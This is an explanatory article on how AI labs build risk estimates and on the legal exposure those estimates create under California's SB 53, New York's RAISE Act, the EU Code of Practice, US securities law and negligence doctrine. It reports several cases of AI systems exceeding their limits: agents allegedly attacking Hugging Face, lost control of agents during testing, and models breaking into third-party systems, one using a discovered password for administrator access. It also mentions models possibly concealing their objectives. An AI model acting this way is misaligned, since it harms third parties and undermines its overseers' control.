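# When an AI Lab's Risk Estimate Must Be Both Accurate and Legally Defensible

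## What is a lab's risk estimate, and who uses it?

AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Around the time they release a model, they try to judge whether someone could use it to cause severe harm, such as by making a biological weapon, or whether it could cause such harm on its own. A lab's risk estimate is its stated judgement, in numbers or words, of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of sabotage by its own models "very low but not negligible".

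An executive may use a lab's risk estimate to decide whether to release a model. A regulator may demand the estimate, an investor may rely on it, and years later a plaintiff's lawyer may show it to a jury. The lab therefore needs the estimate to be accurate (it matches the actual risk) and defensible (the lab can justify having held it). Careful work often meets both standards, but an estimate can meet one without the other.

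### How to build an estimate

Estimating risk starts with a threat scenario, a step-by-step account of who does what with the model and who gets hurt. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) builds its scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. This gives about 560 combinations for cyberattacks alone, which it prunes using historical data and plausibility. It then splits each remaining scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that each step of the attack works, and the damage if the attack succeeds.

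Little data exists for most of these quantities, so experts estimate them. Each expert works alone at first, then revises their answers after a group discussion. The analysts combine the revised figures. The experts first consider a world without AI, then one in which attackers have a model that can solve test tasks up to some level of difficulty. One scenario can take them a month of part-time work.

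An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose some criminal groups want to shut down a regional hospital network with ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) but lack the skill to write it.

| Part of the estimate | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Threat scenario: groups that try in a year | 20 |
| Capability: chance that the model can write the software | 0.5 |
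| Safeguards: chance that a group gets past them | 0.1 |
| Harm: chance that the attack then succeeds | 0.02 |
| Severity: damage from one successful attack | $500 million |

Multiplying the first four rows gives 20 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.02 successful attacks a year, or roughly a 2% annual chance of one. Multiplying that rate by the severity gives an expected loss of $10 million a year.

If 30% of groups get past the safeguards, instead of the 10% the lab estimates, the annual chance rises to about 6% and the expected loss to $30 million, even if every other row is right. A second threefold error in the same direction would make the lab's total too low by a factor of nine. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a plausible total is weak evidence that the individual estimates are accurate.

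Multiplying averages can also understate the risk when the groups most likely to get past the safeguards are also the most likely to succeed afterward. Suppose ten of the groups are skilled: they get past the safeguards 18% of the time, and 4% of their attacks then succeed. The other ten get past 2% of the time and never succeed. The averages are still 10% and 2%, as in the table, but the expected number of successful attacks is now 0.036 a year, nearly double. Murray and colleagues can model a shared cause like skill directly, but they do not link every factor to every other. They note, for example, that this misses the possibility that more attackers may try if success becomes more likely.

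### Capability is one row of the table

A capability estimate is a judgement of whether a model can do something dangerous. It fills only the second row above. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, and that the model's output should be in units of harm and likelihood.

Labs' published safety policies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do and attach safeguards to each one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this as using capability as a proxy for risk. US aviation regulators instead set a limit on harm, saying that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Some AI policies do refer to probability and severity. OpenAI's policy ranks capabilities as "High" or "Critical"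 partly by the harm they could lead to, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found minimal detail on how the company determines probability or severity, and scored its risk modelling methodology at 9%.

The two kinds of estimate can differ widely. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports how 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put the annual risk at 0.3%. That estimate rose fivefold, to 1.5%, on the assumption that AI models had reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

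A second forecast came from a randomised trial of whether AI helps people do laboratory work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, participants judged that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement from AI, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. Both results are opinions about outbreaks that have not happened, so they cannot establish the true ratio, but they show that people with relevant knowledge did not assume that harm rises in proportion to capability.

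### Risk compared with what, and when

Labs also have to choose a baseline. Older safety industries distinguish inherent risk, before any safeguards, from residual risk, which remains after them. AI labs also use marginal risk, which is the risk a lab adds to what others already pose. Absolute risk is the total, regardless of who else contributes.

If a rival's model already gives the ransomware groups nearly the same help, the lab could truthfully say that its release adds almost nothing to the 2% risk, even though the hospitals would still face that risk.

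Anthropic has used "absolute" for two different quantities. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the word for the risk that remains after the company's own safeguards. Its February Risk Report used it for the level of risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. A reader comparing the two documents could easily assume the quantities are the same.

Marginal risk is worth knowing because a decision-maker should hear if refusing to release a model would leave the world no safer. But if each new model raises risk 10% above that of the best model before it, every release looks modest, and after ten releases absolute risk is about 2.6 times its starting level. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns of this "boiling frog" pattern, and notes that developers use different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own last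 model, or a competitor's.

A risk estimate also depends on the date it covers. Under Anthropic's policy, a Risk Report covers the company's models as of a set day, no more than 30 days before publication, and a new report follows every three to six months. The policy requires extra analysis if a significantly more capable model arrives between reports. An estimate for present models can draw on tests of them, but one for next year's models needs a forecast of what they will be able to do, and such forecasts have a poor record. For example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that in 2022, superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) gave this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and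 subject experts gave it 8.6%.

### What accuracy means for an event that has never happened

Accuracy is easy to define for weather forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 10% of the days to which she gave a 10% chance of rain. Nobody can run that check on AI-enabled catastrophes. Even a decade without the hospital attack would barely help distinguish the lab's estimate of 2% a year from an estimate of 6%. The probability of a decade without an attack is 82% if the true annual chance is 2%, and 54% if it is 6%.

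One substitute is to test the estimators on related questions. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) describes a common method, in which analysts ask experts "seed" questions whose answers only the analysts know. For each question, an expert usually gives three values, which she thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over many questions, the analysts can check whether the true answers fall below these values about as often as she predicted. But if the answers share a common cause, one surprise can push them all in the same direction and give a well-calibrated expert a bad score. Questions about AI benchmarks may well have this problem, since faster progress than expected would make many of an expert's estimates wrong at once.

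Skill on the test also may not carry over to judging long-run risks. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions that had resolved with their views on catastrophic risks by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. The people who had done best so far did not lean towards any particular view of the long-run danger. This gives little reason to trust one camp's number over another's, and the camps are far apart. Jan and Charbel, writing on the forum LessWrong, put the gap between experts and superforecasters at a factor of about a hundred.

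The soundness of the reasoning is something an outsider can check without waiting for a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the bar means "given that". Suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Allow one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. The second term is then one in a million, and it swamps the first. The best overall estimate is about a thousand times the report's figure.

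Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary risks, a flaw could just as well mean that the report overstated the danger. But when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher, so doubt raises the estimate. This correction hardly matters for a risk of 10%, but it matters a great deal for a lab whose case for release rests on a tiny number. They suggest finding a second argument that does not depend on the first, since both are less likely to fail than either one alone.

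Finally, an accurate estimator states how uncertain the estimate is. Murray and colleagues ask each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident the expert is that the true value lies between them. They concede that their method probably understates risks dominated by rare, enormous losses. Giving a wide range with a stated confidence differs from hedging, which makes an estimate too vague for any outcome to show it wrong. For example, a lab that predicts a tenfold rise in damage has to revisit its model if nothing changes, while a lab that predicts a "significant" rise can argue about what the word means.

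### What defensible means

An estimate is defensible if it was reasonable on the evidence available at the time, the company documented it, and it fits the company's other statements. If the hospital attack happens in the first year, a lab that estimated 2% may still be able to defend itself, since events with a 2% chance do occur. It would need to show where the 0.1 for safeguards came from and who challenged it. A structured process like the one described above helps because, as *Scalable Delphi* (2026) notes, it leaves an auditable record of the experts' judgement.

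Suppose instead that a tester had told colleagues in a chat message that attackers got past the safeguards about a third of the time, and nobody followed up. Her figure may have been more accurate than the published estimate of 0.1. But her one-line message gives no method, and it makes the published estimate hard to defend. In other cases, extensive and consistent documentation supports a number that is wrong because everyone made the same mistaken assumption.

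Consistency is hard because the same phrase can have several definitions. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves the definition in California's AI transparency law, SB 53, to separate compliance documents. Two statements by one company about "catastrophic risk" may therefore differ without either being false, and someone will have to explain the difference later to a reader who has both.

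### The four users

The executive deciding on release needs the most candid version of the estimate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) sets out the standard procedure, in which a lab estimates the risk, compares it with a limit set in advance, and, if the risk is too high, adds safeguards and estimates again. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If an argument from marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the Risk Report. An estimate that is too low makes a bad release more likely, while one that is too high wastes money and delays a useful product. These decision-makers also benefit from knowing which row of the table is least reliable, because another month of testing would help most there.

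A regulator wants an estimate it can check and compare across companies, but so far the rules give it limited help. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the EU AI Act and SB 53 call for risk assessments but largely leave the method open. The EU's Code of Practice asks for "state of the art" methods without defining them. Two labs could therefore each do conscientious work and still submit estimates that a regulator can't compare.

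Investors mainly want to know what could hurt the company, such as a lawsuit, a ban, or a product it has to withdraw. They care about *material* information, meaning information a reasonable investor would want to know before deciding. A small chance of a disaster that bankrupts the company could be material, as could a much more likely problem that delays its main product. For investors, the severity row includes losses to the business, which a safety team may never have estimated.

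A court is usually the last to use the estimate, after someone has been hurt. It may have to decide whether the company committed *negligence*, a failure to take the care that a reasonable company would have taken in the same position. One way to judge this is to weigh the cost of a precaution against the probability and size of the harm. In *discovery*, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's relevant documents, the plaintiff may obtain drafts, dissenting estimates and the tester's chat message. *Privilege* lets a party withhold certain communications, such as a request to its lawyer for legal advice. A *safe harbour* is a rule that shields conduct or statements from liability if the company meets set conditions.

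Judges also face the problem that Ord and colleagues described, and they have less technical training. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a physicist who spoke of disaster probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when discussing the safety of particle experiments. No judge can recompute such a figure, but a court can ask how likely the people who produced it were to be wrong. To answer that, it needs their assumptions and a record of their disagreements as much as the number.

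## What must a lab tell regulators and investors about risk?

Laws in California, New York and the European Union require the largest AI developers to assess catastrophic risk, but none requires a numerical estimate. US securities law, which makes companies warn investors about risks, doesn't require one either. A lab can still be liable if what it chooses to publish is misleading, and how much it could owe depends on the audience. California's AI law caps the penalty for a misleading statement about catastrophic risk at $1 million per violation, while investors who bought shares under a misleading prospectus could claim billions.

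### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The full text is in the AGORA database of AI laws, under *California SB 53* (2025). Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million the year before.

The law narrowly defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

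The hypothetical ransomware attack on a hospital network has a 2% annual chance of happening and would cause $500 million of damage. A lab could estimate this risk carefully and have no duty under SB 53 to mention it. Criminals run the attack themselves, so it probably fails the test of "no meaningful human oversight", and the damage is too small to qualify unless more than 50 patients die or are seriously injured.

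The definition also sets a baseline by leaving out risk from information that anyone could get, in substantially similar form, from a public source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A lab can therefore exclude risk from information already available in a library or through a search engine, but it can't use a rival's model as the baseline, which would make marginal risk look smallest.

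Each large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, assesses its models against them and responds to the results. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The developer chooses how to express the risk, so if its framework calls for ratings of "low", "medium" and "high", it can comply by publishing the word "low" with a summary of how it reached that rating.

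Developers may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the complete version for five years.

A developer doesn't have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally. For risks from internal use, a large developer instead sends summaries of its assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it picks. The public cannot get these summaries through a records request.

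SB 53 also bans developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If an executive says that attackers get past the safeguards 10% of the time, and sincerely believes it but never read the test results, the statement is made in good faith but isn't reasonable.

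Smaller frontier developers must also obey the ban, but only large ones face penalties, and only the state attorney general can sue for those penalties. The maximum of $1 million per violation is small compared with the revenue of the leading labs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

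#### Does the ban reward silence?

If the law penalizes false statements about risk but not omissions, a cautious lawyer will cross out a lab's numbers. An estimate of "2% a year, assuming that 10% of attackers get past our safeguards" gives the attorney general two figures to check. Describing the risk as "low" gives him very little to check, and a lab that publishes nothing can't have misled anybody.

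Two provisions of SB 53 address this objection. If the lab can show how it reached its 2% and that it took contrary evidence seriously, the exception should protect it even if the figure turns out to be badly wrong. A large developer also can't avoid liability by staying silent, because failing to publish the required summary is a violation with the same maximum penalty.

These answers address silence better than vagueness. After a disaster, the lab that published 2% may still have to argue that the figure was reasonable, with its emails disclosed, while the lab that published "low" may never have to defend its estimate. The attorney general could argue that "low" was misleading if the lab's staff had privately put the risk at 20%, but he would first need to find out what they thought.

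The attorney general might rely on employees for information about a lab's risk estimates. SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting to the attorney general, if those staff have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If a lab's published summary relied on a 10% failure rate for its safeguards against biological weapons work, but a tester had measured 30%, the tester could report the difference. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. They must share these reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except that they need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

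California can use other laws too. In November 2026 its attorney general sued OpenAI over a July incident in which, according to the complaint, about 700 of the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

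To win under the Unfair Competition Law, the state doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended to deceive people. SB 53's good-faith exception won't necessarily help a company in such a case, since it applies only to SB 53's own ban, and that law's duties add to those in other laws. The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. The state also wants court orders and any profits from the alleged conduct.

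The allegation about incidents concerns a count, which is much easier to check than a probability. If the numbers in the complaint are right, comparing 27 with 80 is enough to show the discrepancy. No comparable check can show that a "low" rating should have been "moderate".

### New York's RAISE Act and federal law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so as of December 2026 the state cannot yet enforce it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it, and the amended version closely follows SB 53.

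The amendments removed the provision that would have mattered most for risk estimates, the original bill's ban on releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that ban, a lab's estimate would have helped decide whether a release was legal, giving the lab a strong reason to keep the estimate low. The amended act relies on disclosure instead.

The remaining differences from California are mostly in reporting deadlines and penalties. New York will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

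Federal law could override both states' laws. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order can't itself override a state statute. That would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

### The EU's Code of Practice

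The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and help with weapons of mass destruction. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with the Act either way.

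Signatories must estimate both the probability and the severity of each systemic risk, which is more than SB 53 explicitly requires. The Code lets them express the estimate in quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative form. If the hospital attack were large enough to count as systemic, a lab could rate the risk "moderate", describe it as "probability: unlikely, impact: high", or estimate a 1–5% chance per year and €100 million to €1 billion in damage. Only the numerical ranges would let a regulator compare labs or work out how the risk would change if the safeguards were three times weaker.

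The company includes the estimate in a Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises these models) around the time of release. The public gets at most a summarised version. In the report, the company must justify its conclusion that the risk is acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These conditions may be more useful than the estimate itself. For example, a lab might write that its argument fails if more than 20% of attackers get past the safeguards. The AI Office could have someone measure that share within weeks, but it can't do the same for the 2% estimate.

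Measure 1.1 of the Code also requires a signatory's safety framework to estimate when the company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its existing models has reached. A risk tier is a level of danger the company defines in advance, usually by what a model can do. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

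These forecasts are about capability, so they don't directly measure how likely harm is. But they can be checked within a few years, and a company will make several of them. A lab that gave a 60% chance of reaching the next tier by the following June, and did the same for each tier and type of risk, would soon have a track record. The AI Office could then learn something about the lab's calibration, though perhaps only on capabilities. A lab that prefers not to build such a record can give a five-year range. That range might be honest, given how badly forecasters misjudged AI's progress in mathematics, and the AI Office would have trouble telling honest uncertainty from hedging.

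The AI Act allowed the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models starting August 2, 2026, including for supplying incorrect or misleading information in response to a request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue for the third quarter of 2026 alone is about $500 million. On paper, a lab therefore risks a much larger penalty for misleading the Commission than for misleading California under SB 53.

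### What investors can sue over

Before a company first sells shares to the US public, it must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. The main part of the statement is the prospectus, which includes a *risk factors* section describing the material risks that make the investment speculative.

In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its size in relation to the company. So the company's lawyers need at least a rough idea of the probability to decide what belongs in the prospectus, though they don't need to print it. Since most of the hospital attack's expected cost of $10 million a year falls on the hospitals, a company with Anthropic's revenue might reasonably leave out the risk of the attack itself, but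 it would be much harder to justify omitting a 1% chance that the attack leads Congress to ban the company's main product.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if a registration statement contained a false statement of material fact, or omitted a material fact that investors needed to avoid being misled. They do not have to prove that anyone intended to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot.

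A buyer's damages are roughly the price paid, capped at the original offering price, minus what the shares are later worth. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, reports that Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in all. If investors discovered a misleading statement and the price fell to $60, the claims could in principle reach $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion. Anthropic could reduce that amount by showing that the price fell for another reason.

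#### When an opinion is misleading

A risk estimate is largely an opinion. The Supreme Court explained how Section 11 applies to opinions in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had written in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug companies were legal. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks, and investors sued.

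The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can still mislead by omission, because a reasonable investor assumes that the speaker has some basis for it. A company can be liable if it omits material facts about what it knew or how it looked into the question, and those facts conflict with what the investor would assume.

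Suppose that a lab's prospectus contained the sentence "We believe that the risk of a catastrophic incident involving our models is very low." The outcome of a lawsuit would depend on what lay behind it:

- If the executives privately thought the risk was high, the sentence is false, because they did not hold the belief.
- If they believed it but nobody had carried out an assessment, the sentence is probably misleading, since investors would expect a company to have looked.
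- If one tester disagreed and her more senior colleagues had considered her view and rejected it, the sentence is probably safe, even if she was right. The Court gave a very similar example, in which a single junior lawyer doubts that a practice is legal and six senior ones approve it.
- If the lab's own tests had repeatedly contradicted the estimate and the prospectus left them out, investors would have a strong case.

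Giving a reason for an opinion about risk creates further legal exposure, because the reason can be a false statement of fact. For example, a lab might say, "We believe the risk is very low because only 10% of attackers get past our safeguards." If the tests showed 30%, the 10% figure is false even if the lab sincerely believes the risk is very low. Including the reason makes the statement much more useful to an investor, but also easier to sue over.

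#### No safe harbour for a first offering

Since 1995, a federal safe harbour has protected many companies' *forward-looking statements*, such as forecasts of sales. The safe harbour applies if the company labels the statement as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Even without the warnings, investors who sue lose unless they prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false.

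Congress excluded initial public offerings from the statute's protection for forecasts. The usual explanation is that a company selling shares to the public for the first time has no public record of forecasts for investors to judge it by, and strong reasons to exaggerate. Even without that protection, courts can find that clear warnings beside a forecast kept it from misleading anyone.

The S-1 is therefore one of the riskiest places for a lab to publish a probability of catastrophe. Once the company has listed and files regular reports, the same forecast can qualify for protection in an annual report. A statement about the present, such as how often attackers get past the safeguards, would not qualify in either document.

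Private labs file no registration statement. They can still be liable for defrauding people who buy their shares, but those buyers generally have to prove intent or recklessness. OpenAI is still private and, according to Ortutay, does not plan to go public until 2027.

### Anthropic's S-1

Anthropic made its S-1 public on October 26, 2026. Its risk factors run to 69,800 words, about 30% of the document (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*), while Meta's ran to 15,600 (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). They fill 93 pages, compared with 38 for SpaceX (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

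A long list of risks is weak evidence of candour. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies initial public offerings, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly include a sprawling list. Leaving out a risk can lead to a lawsuit, but including an extra one is unlikely to.

*Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the filing's best-known passage in full. The passage says "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if companies build or run it without appropriate safeguards. Read literally, this reports only that people have raised concerns, so it would be true whether the actual risk were one in a million or one in three. Under *Omnicare*, it's hard to see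 how investors could attack it as an insincere opinion, because Anthropic doesn't give its own opinion there.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, complains that the S-1 mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger "quite a lot". Mills calls the same document an unusually candid warning. Each description fits part of the document. Anthropic is quite specific about what its models can do and what has already gone wrong. It tells investors that its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. It also says that four of its models got into real third-party systems without authorisation during cybersecurity tests, and that in one case a model used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access.

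Anthropic also admits that its safeguards are "incomplete" and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", according to ABC News. The words "have been" matter legally because a company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic thinks its ability to measure its models' alignment might decline as the models get better at concealing their objectives. She also quotes a warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

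In the hospital example's terms, investors get a good deal of information about capability, some about safeguards, a hint about severity and almost nothing about likelihood. None of the warnings that ABC News, Nolan, Mills and Ortutay quote includes a probability. The closest is a warning that models could advance faster than safety measures, which "could increase the likelihood of safety incidents", but it gives no baseline likelihood.

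Nolan notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an employee put it above 10% shortly before the filing. Investors would struggle to argue that Anthropic misled them by leaving these figures out, because they were already in the news. They would have a stronger case if the company left out an unpublished estimate by its safety team that contradicted something in the prospectus.

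Chakravorti observes that Anthropic's prospectus lists the company's own public statements about AI risk as a risk factor, because they "may be used against us in litigation". He also objects that the prospectus presents harms only as costs that might fall on Anthropic, and he proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", to cover harms to everyone else.

### Do these filings warn of the harms that happen?

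In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested how well risk factors cover the harm that AI systems later cause. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 SEC filings by 328 companies that had provided or used the systems involved. Two AI models sorted the incidents and the filings' passages about AI into the same 24 types of risk. A human coder agreed closely with the main model on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages.

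For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had an annual filing in force beforehand and made another regular filing afterwards. The researchers checked whether the company had warned of that type of risk before the incident and whether it did afterwards.

| | Warned of this type of risk before | Did not warn before |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed it afterwards** | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| **Did not disclose it afterwards** | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

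In half of the cases, the company never mentioned the type of risk. Filings covered 67% of "system failures", such as security flaws and false output, but only 2% of "social system harms", such as disinformation and damage to the news media. Some matches between filings and incidents could be luck, because a company that lists more risks will match more incidents. To check, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year. By luck alone, companies would have warned in advance of 29% of the social system harms, but they had warned of only 1%.

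The researchers think a harm enters the filings once someone can make the company pay for it. A person whose privacy a company violates can complain or sue, but nobody owns the information ecosystem. This explanation fits the legal definition of materiality, as does the finding that Amazon had warned of the relevant risk in only 8 of 150 incidents and Apple in 12 of 72. Those rates may be low because a single incident matters little to an investor in a company of that size. But the study measured disclosures, not costs, so it can't rule out that some companies omitted material risks. It also doesn't show that any of them broke the law.

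The share of incidents whose type of risk the company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies rarely updated their warnings in response to incidents. When a company had already disclosed the type of risk, it left the passage unchanged 45% of the time and made only unrelated changes another 44% of the time. Companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

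Even the 2026 figure probably makes the filings look more thorough than they were, since a general sentence about AI errors could count as a warning about a specific accident. The researchers therefore treat their estimate of coverage as an upper limit. Under a looser standard that counted any mention of harm from AI as a warning, 26% of the incidents across the whole period would still have had none.

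The sample also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which the researchers link to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. Anthropic was also private throughout the period. Its S-1 names so many kinds of harm that a similar study would probably count most of its future incidents as disclosed in advance, even though investors had never learned how likely Anthropic thought those incidents were.

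## How can a risk estimate be used in court?

A company that keeps its risk estimates out of its public filings may still have to hand them over when someone sues. Investors can use them to challenge a prospectus. People injured by a product can use them to show that the company was negligent and, in the worst cases, that it should pay punitive damages as well as compensation.

### From a chat message to a jury

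In the hospital example, the lab assumed that 10% of criminal groups would get past its safeguards, but a tester told colleagues in a chat message that the figure was about a third. Suppose a group then shuts down the hospitals, and the hospitals sue the lab. In discovery, the lab has to hand over the message unless privilege covers it. The hospitals' lawyers can also question the tester under oath about what she found, whom she told and what they did next.

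The judge then decides whether the jury may see the message. US courts generally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement that someone offers to prove its content is true. But the hospitals can offer the message to show that the lab had received a warning, which doesn't depend on whether a third was the right figure.

To win, the hospitals have to prove the four things listed in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995): a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage. The message helps mostly with breach. It shows that an employee had warned of the weakness, so some of the lab's staff knew about it and the lab could have foreseen the attack. It also gives the jury a number for judging whether better safeguards would have been worth their cost. It can't prove causation, so the hospitals still need to show that the attackers used this model and that better safeguards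 would have stopped them.

The lab can produce its own documents. If senior staff repeated the test, got 10% and recorded why the earlier result was wrong, the exchange becomes evidence that the lab took warnings seriously. If nobody replied to the tester, the lab will have a much harder time showing that it did.

The law professor Gabriel Weil explains in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that the judge decides what duty the company owed and the jury decides whether the company breached it. The vast majority of cases settle before trial, as Kamin and Rachlinski note, so a damaging message often matters because it raises the price of settling.

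### The Hand formula

Courts and legal scholars often describe reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Let B be the burden (cost) of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Under this formula, a company that skips the precaution is negligent if B < P × L.

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it. The cost should then be compared with the reduction in expected harm:

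B < (P without the precaution − P with it) × L

Suppose that a disaster would cost $10 billion, and that a $4 million precaution would halve its probability over the coming year.

| Probability without the precaution | Probability with it | Expected saving | Skipping the precaution looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | $5 million | negligent |
| 0.08% | 0.04% | $4 million | borderline |
| 0.05% | 0.025% | $2.5 million | reasonable |

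The lab's conduct is the same in every row, and so is the disaster. Only the estimate changes, and the verdict changes with it.

A lab can't protect itself just by writing down 0.05%, because the jury has to decide what a reasonable lab would have believed. Weil expects each side to call its own expert on that question. The lab's internal estimate carries special weight when it hurts the lab. If the safety team wrote 0.1% and the executives used 0.05%, the plaintiffs can build much of their case from the lab's own files. If everyone at the lab wrote 0.05%, the plaintiffs can still argue that the lab chose a convenient number.

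The severity figure can change the verdict too. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) describes a short memo that engineer Edward Ivey wrote for General Motors in 1973. Ivey valued each death in a fuel fire at $200,000 and concluded that preventing all such fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car. He added that it was impossible to put a value on human life.

The memo resurfaced in a 1999 trial over a Chevrolet Malibu that caught fire in a crash. The plaintiffs said that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car, so by Ivey's figures the change wasn't worth making. Viscusi redid the calculation with $7 million per death, a typical value in economic research at the time, and got a benefit of $77 per car.

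### When knowledge justifies punishment

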